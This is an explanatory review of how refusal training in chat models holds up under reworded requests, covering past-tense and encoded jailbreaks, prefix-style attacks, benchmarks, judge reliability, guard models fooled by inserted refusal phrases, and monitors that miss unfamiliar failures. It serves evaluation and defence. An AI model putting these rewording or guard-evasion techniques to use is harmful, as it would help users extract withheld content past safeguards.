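# How well refusals trained by preference optimisation or unlearning hold up on reworded and unfamiliar requests

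## Refusal training and the kinds of request it has not seen

A chat model refuses a request when its response withholds the harmful content the request asks for, whatever words it uses. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the neighbour is away, a curt apology is a refusal, and so is an offer to help the user phone the neighbour, as long as the response doesn't explain how to get past the lock. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to refuse in this broader sense. The model refuses clearly unsafe requests, suggesting something safe where possible, and gives only the harmless part of the answer when a question has both innocent and harmful uses.

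Developers use a limited set of examples to train models to refuse, and users word their requests in ways those examples did not cover. Whether models still refuse these requests has varied with the training method, the kind of rewording and the generation of model.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide the making of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and so acquires most of what it knows, including how locks work. In instruction tuning, developers train it on instructions with good answers, so that it does what a user asks. Neither stage limits which tasks it will take on, and a model that stopped here would try to answer the question about the neighbour's house like any other. Safety training comes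 last, and developers have several ways of doing it:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers, here refusals to harmful requests.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers without a reward model, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
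- Unlearning lowers the probability of chosen answers, here harmful ones, while trying to keep the model's other abilities.

RLHF, DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) are all forms of preference optimisation. ORPO combines SFT and a preference term in a single training objective. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusals to three open models of eight or nine billion parameters by SFT, by SFT on written reasoning that justified each safety decision, and by ORPO. They found that the method, as well as the data, changed how a model computes a refusal internally.

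A trained refusal is also different from a block by a separate filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that stop some requests about biology and cybersecurity, but the company ran its main tests of harmful requests with those classifiers switched off. A test of the whole product would have counted the classifiers' blocks as refusals by the model.

### Why the examples have to generalise

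No training set can contain every wording of every harmful request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) conclude that refusal training therefore depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. The model has to generalise a long way. Jain and colleagues note that safety datasets are often much smaller and less diverse than pretraining data, and are generally in English.

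A single word usually doesn't settle whether a request is harmful. Jain and colleagues split a request into a task and the thing the task applies to. The task "design" is dangerous when applied to a bomb but not to a bicycle, and a question about the history of bombs is harmless. In the running example, the harm depends on whose house it is, because a tenant without keys would also use "get into", "locked" and "house" when writing to a locksmith.

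A training set might contain a few hundred requests about burglary, all direct English questions in the present tense and each followed by a refusal, mixed with ordinary chat about cooking and homework. A model could fit this set by learning to refuse help with entering other people's homes. It could fit it equally well by learning to refuse any question about getting past a lock, or only questions that look like the ones in the set. These rules give the same output on every training example, so the examples don't determine which one the model learns. The rules differ only on other requests. For example, the rule about locks would refuse a tenant who is locked out, while the rule based on resemblance could let the model help a burglar who asks in French. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call the cues that a model picks up from such data refusal triggers,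 and attribute the refusal of harmless requests to the harmless cues among them.

Quick success in training is weak evidence about which rule a model has learned. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained the 2024 model Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with one fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. In each run the model reproduced its sentence almost word for word within about 100 training steps, even on harmful requests held back from training. A high refusal rate on held-back requests of the same kind therefore takes little training to reach. It shows that the model can tell that dataset's harmful requests from its harmless ones, but not that it can recognise burglary wherever it comes up.

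A trained refusal is robust to a specified change in the request if the model still refuses the same harmful content after the change and still answers harmless requests. The change has to be specified because a model can keep refusing under one kind of change and fail under another. The definition includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise count as perfectly robust.

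### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the requests a model was trained on and those it receives later. Requests of the same kind as the training examples are in-distribution, and requests that differ from them in some stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD). The table below applies the main kinds of shift to the locked-house example, assuming the training examples are direct English questions about burglary.

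| Shift | What changes | The locked house |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording | The user asks about entering the place next door without a key |
| Tense | The time the request refers to | The user asks how burglars used to get into houses like that one |
| Language | The language of the request | The user asks the same question in Korean |
| Format | The form of the request or of the answer | The user wants the method as a table, or writes the question in a code |
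| Added context | The setting or reason around the request | The user presents the question as research for a crime novel |
| Several turns | The request arrives in pieces | The conversation starts with types of lock and moves on to the neighbour's door |
| New harm category | The harm itself | The user wants to empty the neighbour's bank account |

Paraphrasing a request, translating it or changing its format leaves the content the same, so the right response stays the same. Changing the tense or context can change the right response. A question about how Victorian burglars worked may be plain history, and a burglary scene in a novel can usually be written without usable instructions. Anyone who builds such a test has to check that the reworded request still asks for harmful content, or the test will count harmless answers as failures. A request from a new harm category has different content,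 so it tests whether training on burglary taught the model anything about harm in general, rather than robustness in the strict sense.

How much a rewording changes a request in a human reader's eyes is a poor guide to whether a model will still refuse it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that leading 2024 models often failed to refuse requests put in the past tense, though they cite studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. Most people would call a translation into Korean a bigger change than a switch to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect, but did not test, that a model has similar internal representations of the same idea in two languages and different ones for two tenses.

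Developers now test for several of these shifts. Anthropic tests its models with single harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 policy areas, and separately runs long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards something harmful. In September 2026, reviewers found that Anthropic's new model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It also sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. Anthropic describes these patterns as not pervasive.

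### Attacks, and changes in the model

Ordinary rewording should be distinguished from a deliberately optimised attack. Someone who asks about the neighbour's house in an unusual way has only phrased a request differently. In an optimised attack, a person or a program tries many inputs, observes how the model responds, and adjusts them until one gets through. Both count as jailbreaks, the usual name for inputs that get a model to give content it was trained to withhold. Anthropic tests resistance to deliberate circumvention separately from ordinary harmful requests. In one such test, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point to try something else.

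There is no sharp boundary between rewording a request and searching for a prompt that gets past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did no such search, but they tried twenty rewordings of each request and counted a success if any one of them worked, which is more attempts than most users would make. Anthropic's simulated user in the long conversations also has a harmful goal from the start. Still, a test of one kind cannot replace a test of the other. In 2024, character strings optimised against a different model drew harmful answers from GPT-4o on 1% of requests, while putting the requests in the past tense worked on most of them.

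Refusals can also fail on unchanged requests, because later training has changed the model. Zhang and colleagues trained several open models to refuse, then tested them on the same harmful requests before and after further fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, they compared nine ways of writing the refusals used in training. With the one that held up best, 11% of answers were harmful before the further fine-tuning and 70% after it. Earlier work that they cite found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

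Resistance to harmful requests can also weaken, though less severely, between one release and the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two November 2026 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the same writer notes that Anthropic's newest model slipped on some harmlessness scores, though most of the rates remain very high. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a trainer who fine-tunes that version has to run the test again.

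### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The most widely used account of why refusals fail comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who distinguish two failure modes.

Competing objectives arise when a request brings a model's safety training into conflict with other things it has learned to do. For example, a user might make a harmful request and also tell the model to begin its answer with an eager promise to help. Instruction tuning favours following that instruction because it looks harmless. Once the model has written the eager opening, pretraining favours continuing in the same vein, because text that starts that way rarely turns into a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to 3% of them when asked directly and to 22% when told to begin with an eager phrase. When told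 to begin with only a greeting, it gave harmful answers to 6%, which suggests that the higher rate was due to the content of the eager opening.

Mismatched generalisation arises when a request lies outside the safety training but within what the model can do. The main example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A large model learns to read it in pretraining, but safety training probably contains no encoded requests. The model could therefore understand an encoded question about the neighbour's lock without having learned to refuse it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both question and answer were encoded. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

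These rates describe models from 2023 and are out of date, but the argument that Wei and colleagues built on them has held up better. They argued that making a model larger does not remove competing objectives if it is trained in the same way, because the conflict is in what the training rewards, and that each new ability may fall outside what safety training covers. They acknowledged that they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm the two failure modes only indirectly.

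Assigning a failure to one mode or the other is harder than the definitions suggest. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and classifies a harmful request disguised as an educational question under competing objectives. But the same failure could occur because the training set had no educational questions in it. Adding examples of the new form and seeing refusals return, as they did for the past tense, would not settle the question, because training may also fix failures caused by competing objectives. Wei and colleagues count role-play prompts as a case of competing objectives, and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, refused all of them.

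### What a trainer has to find out

Someone who trains refusals needs to know whether the model refuses what it was taught to refuse, whether it refuses the same content in a new form, and which requests it refuses wrongly.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues presented as role play, apparently because it had learned to. But it complied with each of the 32 requests in at least one of the other forms they tried. It also refused a harmless request placed inside the role-play prompts. Testing only harmful role play would have missed both failures.

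The first thing to test is whether the model refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, because if it still answers them, it has not learned the refusal and there is nothing to generalise. Its responses to unfamiliar harmful requests and to harmless ones then need to be measured together, on the same version of the model. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both across several families of benchmark, on the grounds that stronger safety training can also increase refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic reports both measures for Claude Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the model avoided assisting with 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the claude.ai website, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, it avoided assisting with 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34%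 of harmless ones.

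## Building a test set of shifted requests

A test of how well refusals generalise has to change the form of a request while keeping its harmful content. The test builder first chooses the harmful content and the kinds of shift to keep out of training. They then write the shifted requests, check that each one still asks for the same content, add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and look for overlap with the training data.

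### Fixing the content and holding out kinds of shift

The test set starts with a list of plain harmful requests, each with a note of what a harmful answer would contain. For the locked house, the note might read "a way past the lock that works without the owner's help". Every later version of a request must ask for the content in its note.

The list should cover topics evenly, which older collections do not. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics and found that requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. They wrote new requests until every topic had ten. Their topics include legal, medical and financial advice, which some developers want their models to give. A trainer should therefore leave out any requests that the model's policy allows.

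Before any rewording, the trainer runs the plain requests and sets aside those that the model already answers. Some recent models still answer plain requests that they should refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak.

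Next, before training, the trainer chooses whole kinds of shift, such as all past-tense requests or everything in Korean, and removes them from the training data. Holding out only individual prompts doesn't test how the model handles forms that training left out. If the training set has past-tense questions about burglary and the test set has past-tense questions about fraud, a good score shows only that the model can carry a past-tense refusal to a new topic. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned a model on past-tense requests, they trained on 50 harmful behaviours and tested on 50 others, all in the past tense, so they measured how well the fix carries over to new topics.

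A kind of shift held out for testing is useful only until someone trains on it. If a trainer sees failures in Korean and adds Korean refusals to the training data, the final test needs another language or another kind of shift.

### Writing the shifted versions

Researchers usually have a language model reword the requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2024, and gave it a short instruction with three worked examples. They thought a stronger model would add little for such a simple change.

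Xie and colleagues produced a wider set. They first put all 440 of their base requests into the imperative, so that every shift had the same starting point, and then rewrote each request in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 more. The variants fall into four groups:

- Six change the style: a question, slang, an uncommon dialect, technical terms, misspellings and role play.
- Five add persuasion, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement.
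- Four encode the text, for example in Morse code.
- Five translate it, into French, Simplified Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam.

Each variant changes the request in only one way, so a failure has one likely cause. If a misspelt question in Tamil gets past a refusal, the cause might be the spelling, the question form or the language. Each request should also have the same number of variants of each kind, because more attempts give a model more chances to fail.

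### Checking that the request still asks for the same thing

Rewording a request can change what the user is asking for, a problem known as meaning drift. The past tense is the hard case, because a user who asks a question like the one about Victorian burglars may want only history, which a model is right to give.

Drift can remove refusals almost completely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or a text to send, that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Language models rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Each rewritten request was tried afresh four times, and 263 of the 265 were never refused. The originals came from collections of harmless and controversial prompts, so the result may not hold for clearly dangerous ones. In a test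 set, drift on this scale could be mistaken for a failure of refusal training.

Rewording a request in the past tense can change what it asks for. In one of the worked examples that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave their rewriting model, a request to write a harmful social media post becomes a question about how people had encouraged the same behaviour. A model can answer that question fully with an explanation, without writing a post.

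Their grading gave some protection against drift, because the judges compared each answer with the original request, not the reworded one. But this rule can also overstate how well refusals hold. If the reworded question has drifted into history and the model gives a harmless historical answer, the judge marks it as safe, and the trainer may conclude that the refusal held even though the model never refused. Drift can therefore raise or lower the measured rate, depending on how the judge works, and grading alone will not remove this effect.

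A better safeguard is to have someone who has not seen any model's answers read the original and reworded requests side by side and write down what a complete answer to each would give the user. If the two differ, the reworded request is removed from the harmful set. Jordan used language models for a similar task, showing them each request alone and asking whether a cooperative answer would be something usable or only a stance or explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, but an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model agreed on only 75.9% of 399 borderline cases. Automatic labels can settle the easy cases, but borderline cases need human labels, preferably from two people.

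To measure the remaining doubt, the test pairs each past-tense request that still seeks a usable method with a past-tense question on the same subject that seeks only history. For example, the first might ask how burglars defeated a lock that is still on sale, in enough detail to repeat it, and the second might ask when burglars began to avoid occupied houses. If a model refuses the direct request but answers both past-tense prompts, the change of tense probably stopped the refusal. If it refuses both, it is reacting to the subject or to particular words. The correct result is to refuse only the request for a method, which a test made up entirely of harmful requests cannot distinguish from refusing everything about burglary.

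### Harmless requests and overlap with the training data

Harmless requests should match the harmful ones in form as well as topic. After fine-tuning a model on refusals of past-tense requests, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones by topic. Putting those harmless requests into the past tense would have shown whether the model had begun to refuse questions about the past in general.

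The search for overlap starts with exact copies, then near copies. Xie and colleagues found that 26 of their 440 base requests were identical to entries in the earlier datasets they had drawn on, and they used a measure of shared words to look for close matches among the rest. Overlap is easier to miss when one dataset borrows from another. JailbreakBench, a popular set of 100 harmful requests, took some of them from AdvBench, an older set. Anyone who trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench will therefore test partly on the training data.

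These checks require access to the training data. If another company trained the model, a tester cannot rule out that the data included public prompts. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, argue that one score on a fixed public test cannot distinguish a real repair from memorisation of the test. A tester can avoid this problem by using new requests and keeping them private until the final run, but each set works only once, because a trainer who sees the requests can train on them.

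### The past tense as a test of one shift

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the best-known test of a single shift, on models from 2024. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, which span ten categories of harm, as a past-tense question 20 times. A request counted as a success if at least one of its rewordings got a harmful answer. They then repeated the procedure in the future tense. The table gives attack success rates, the share of requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

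| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The 20 tries explain only part of the rise, because a single past-tense version already succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's rate after 20 tries was 65%. Llama-3 8B's low figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it was the only model run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals.

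The future tense works as a control. If any rewording by GPT-3.5 Turbo, tried 20 times, were enough to get past a refusal, both tenses would have succeeded about equally often. Their success rates were far apart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the future tense still worked on most requests, which suggests that part of the effect came from turning a command into a question or from having many tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the tenses may differ because the training data contains more harmful requests about the future, or because models treat past events as less dangerous. Their results fit both explanations. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the heading for the future-tense ones, so a reader cannot repeat the future-tense test from the paper alone.

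For most models, rewording requests in the past tense worked on nearly all those about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that certain words make these requests easier to recognise. It was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event. Meaning drift may explain some of those cases, since asking how people once wrote such poems does not produce the poem.

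The o1-preview result shows why a tester should read the answers as well as count them. By the judge's count, o1-preview, which OpenAI built to reason at length before answering, did little better than GPT-4o, but many of its answers were vaguer. For instance, some gave general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI also ran a filter in front of the o1 models that blocked 78% of the direct requests on average and 27% of the past-tense ones, so the change to past tense weakened the filter as well as the model's own refusals.

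Few retests cover newer models, and they do not settle how current chat models respond to past-tense requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) included such requests in its tests of diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Without added defences, LLaDA-8B gave harmful answers to 50% of the past-tense requests and to 14% of a set of direct ones. For Dream-7B the rates were 10% and 0%. Both are small models from 2025. The two sets contain different requests, so the difference in each model's rates may reflect content as well as tense. Dream-7B also refused 28% of a set of harmless prompts, against 12% for LLaDA-8B, so its lower rates of harmful answers may partly come from refusing more requests of every kind.

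Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, reports that past-tense wording also bypasses refusals in image-generation models. Tests of other shifts do cover recent chat models. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports safety failures in models including GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro when a harmful request is written as a multiple-choice question. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive rewording succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

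### What the public benchmarks contain

Most published results use a few public collections. In August 2026, Jordan ran four of the six collections below on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each prompt was tried once, and a response counted as a refusal only when two judges agreed that it was one. The last column gives the range across the six models.

| Benchmark | Contents | Size | Refused, August 2026 |
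|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Requests on 44 topics, with 20 variants of each | 440, plus 8,800 variants | Not run |
| WildJailbreak | Plain harmful and harmless prompts, and harmful ones disguised as jailbreaks | Hundreds of thousands, with over 80,000 disguised harmful ones | Not run |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, published with a graded scoring method | 313 | 81–98% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences | 191 after Jordan removed duplicates; the full set is larger | 60–98% |
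| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, and harmless ones on the same topics | 100 of each | Harmful 70–96%, harmless 3–10% |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look unsafe | 250 | 0.4–2.8% |

The low ends of the ranges for harmful requests make some models look weaker than they are. Claude Opus 5 wrote a refusal to 60% of the HarmBench requests, but Anthropic's separate classifier stopped another 35% before the model could finish an answer. In the remaining 6% or so, the classifier did not block the request and at least one of the two judges did not recognise a refusal.

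SORRY-Bench is the only one of the six that systematically varies the form of each request. WildJailbreak has far more disguised prompts, but they combine many changes, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure. The other four consist mainly of plain requests, both harmful and harmless, so the tester has to write the shifted versions.

All six datasets have been public since 2024 or earlier, so any of them may be in the training data of a current model. WildJailbreak is the most likely, because it is large enough to train on and researchers already do so. Hazimeh and colleagues trained a detector on part of it, and Wang and colleagues used it to train refusals. XSTest is now close to useless for ranking leading models. Their near-zero refusal rates could mean that they have learned to recognise harmless requests in general, or only these 250. On FalseReject, a harmless set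 from 2025, the same six models refused between 15% and 45% of prompts. A near-perfect XSTest score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat other harmless requests. The contrast does not prove that anyone trained on XSTest, because FalseReject is also harder by design.

### Measuring distance from the training examples

Sorting requests into kinds treats each shift as either present or absent, but shifts can also be graded by measuring how far each test prompt lies from the training examples. This measurement uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, because texts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar numbers. Wang set out such a test in the seminar slides *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (May 2026) and published the results with colleagues the same month.

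They chose 47 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that had many close neighbours in the dataset, and trained three open models to refuse them: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then tested each model on 2,999 other prompts, picked to lie at varied distances. The distance of a test prompt x is

z(x) = the smallest value of ‖e(x) − e(s)‖ over all training prompts s,

where e(x) is the embedding of x and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A prompt is therefore close if it resembles any one of the 47. Each model answered every test prompt ten times, and a separate model labelled each reply, which gave a refusal rate for each prompt.

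In all three models, the refusal rate after training depended strongly on a prompt's distance from the training examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training generalised only locally, to prompts near those examples. The models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything, and their scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points. Anyone repeating the test should also plot the refusal rates from before training, as Wang and colleagues did, because the models may already have refused prompts at some distances more often than at others.

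The same paper turns this local reach into a simple model of testing. A trained refusal covers every request within some distance ε of a training example, and the miss ratio is the share of new test requests that fall outside the covered area. In the paper's example, an evaluator has five requests, evenly spaced around a circle of circumference 1, and sends one per round. After each round, the trainer adds that request to the training set, along with one reworded version, which lies a third or two thirds of the way round the circle from the original. A reworded version of one request can come no closer to another of the five than |1/3 − 2/5| = 1/15. If ε is smaller than that, the reworded examples cover none of the evaluator's other requests, and all five get through before they are added to the training set. With ε = 0.08, slightly more than 1/15, only three get through. In this model, adding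 reworded examples to the training set helps only if they land close to what later users ask.

Another of their experiments supports holding out whole kinds of shift from training. They applied 13 transformations, such as paraphrasing a prompt as a direct question or asking for a formatted answer, and compared the embeddings before and after. For each transformation they fitted one rule, y ≈ αx + b, which scales every embedding x by the same number α and moves it by the same amount b. These rules accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the new embeddings. If a transformation moves most prompts similarly, a few examples of it in the training set may reveal much about the rest.

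The measured distance depends on which model supplies the embeddings and on how the tester condenses a whole prompt into one list of numbers, although three ways of condensing it all gave a clear effect. That result comes from three models from 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, and one judge model labelled all the replies. Two requests can also be close together without asking for the same thing, since a historian's question about burglary may lie very close to a burglar's. Testers therefore need to check for meaning drift, as they do in a test built from named kinds of shift. Recording both the distance and the kind of shift lets a trainer see whether refusals fail more often on past-tense requests than on other requests equally far from the training examples.

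## Grading the answers and computing the rates

A tester has to label each of the model's answers to the shifted requests. A single label such as "jailbroken" mixes three things: whether the answer is worded as a refusal, whether it contains harmful content, and whether anyone could use that content. The table shows all three for four possible answers to the burglar's question about the neighbour's lock.

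| Answer | Refusal wording | Harmful content | Useful to the burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short apology | Yes | No | No |
| An apology followed by a working method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A confident method that would open no lock | No | Depends on the rubric | No |
| An account of how locks work, without a method | No | No | No |

An answer that apologises and then gives a working method is not a refusal, because it still provides what the user asked for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore use refusal only as a first signal. Unless an answer is a clear refusal, they give it two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. An answer that condemns burglary and then explains how to do it counts as a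 violation because it scores 2 on help, even though it scores 0 on acceptance.

Rubrics differ most in how they grade answers that comply but are useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) labelled answers by the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. StrongREJECT's rubric instead rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Rubrics also differ on safe partial answers. The rubric in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) counts an answer to a different question as a refusal if it gives the user nothing useful towards the original one. Other rubrics classify such an answer as evasive.

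### How each kind of judge errs

The simplest way to judge answers is word matching. *INSEP* (2026) checks the first 150 characters of an answer for 23 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it counts an answer that apologises and then gives a harmful method as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use other words. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put direct harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, their word-matching judge counted 34% as successful attacks, while GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, also used as judges, each counted 1%. Word matching would probably mistake more refusals for successful attacks with newer models that decline by offering something safe.

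Researchers can grade answers with a trained classifier, which is a model fine-tuned to label them, or a prompted judge, which is a general chat model given grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small prompted judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions or test large commercial models, so these results are weak evidence about the best prompted judges.

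*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared eight judge models of different sizes. Each sorted the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama-3.1-8B to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. On another 900 answers, from Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. Labelling every answer a refusal would have produced nearly as much agreement, because the reference judge called 71.6% of the answers refusals.

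The small judges mostly misclassified compliant answers as evasive, often because the request was in the past tense. The reference judge found 63 compliant answers to past-tense requests in the Gemma set, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of them compliant. Bin Safi's rubric listed educational overviews among the signs of evasion, and an answer about how people once did something looks like such an overview. A judge that makes this error could make a model seem robust to past-tense requests when it isn't. Printing the number of answers in each class exposes the problem without human labels, since a result of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones should be checked.

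More structured instructions help graders match human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six grading methods, five of them on the same underlying model. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of another. StrongREJECT came second on both. JailbreakBench's single-verdict prompt reached 85.5% on the second set, which contained no outright refusals, but about 35% of the answers it labelled as successful attacks were not. The first set may have favoured JADES because JADES's developers built it, but they did not build the second.

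Human graders also disagree with one another. Nine reviewers labelled 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, and their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scales it was based on. Human graders also need to see the original request. The annotators in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) judged each answer against that request, without knowing that the model might have received a reworded version.

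### When refusal wording hides harmful content

Guard models are classifiers that developers use to filter harmful content, and testers often use them to judge answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues tested whether adding a refusal phrase could make a guard model pass a harmful answer. They took answers that people had labelled harmful and inserted one of three short refusals at the start, middle or end, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted the answers that a guard model flagged without a refusal but passed with at least one of the three. As a control, they inserted unrelated sentences, such as a fact about the capital of France.

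The test covered nine guard models from six families. The worst affected, WildGuard-7B, changed its verdict from harmful to safe on 37.7% of the harmful answers in one test set when the refusal came first. The control sentences changed its verdict on 0.7%. WildGuard had originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers, so the refusals made it miss more than half of those it had caught. On another test set, a refusal at the end changed its verdict on 59.4% of the harmful answers.

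The training data is a likely cause. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard can fit those examples by labelling any answer that contains refusal wording "unharmful". Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were much less affected, with rates of about 5%, close to their control rates. They also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the data caused the difference.

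These rates show that a guard can undercount harmful answers from a model that has learned to apologise and then give the harmful content anyway. They do not measure how often chat models do this, because they come from edited answers. A tester can check for undercounting by adding a refusal phrase to a few answers known to be harmful and grading them again. An opening refusal can also mislead people. In Gao's audit of 80 such edited answers, it misled an annotator twice.

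### Judges on unfamiliar answers

Distribution shift affects judges too. In May 2026, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors, models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

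At that threshold, a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 38.8% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. It caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks and none of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. Its high score on familiar conversations did not predict its score on unfamiliar ones, though its training data was narrow by design, and commercial guards trained on more kinds of failure may do better.

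Adding a detector for unusual conversations raised the average to 44.8%, but the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. That rate fell to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data. Without such examples, a tester who uses this kind of detector on translated requests could mistake an unfamiliar language for harm.

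Schwinn and colleagues found that judges did little better than chance on answers to jailbreaks. This seems to contradict Mu's results, largely because the two studies graded different kinds of answers. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By their counts, people rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. Using only flagged answers removed most of the easy refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to contested answers and not to a whole test.

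Using more judges did not reliably solve the problem, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict on some requests. A tester therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from each kind of shift, including answers the judge marked as safe.

### Computing the rates

Two rates summarise the labels:

ASR = harmful requests that received a harmful answer ÷ all harmful requests tested

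over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests tested

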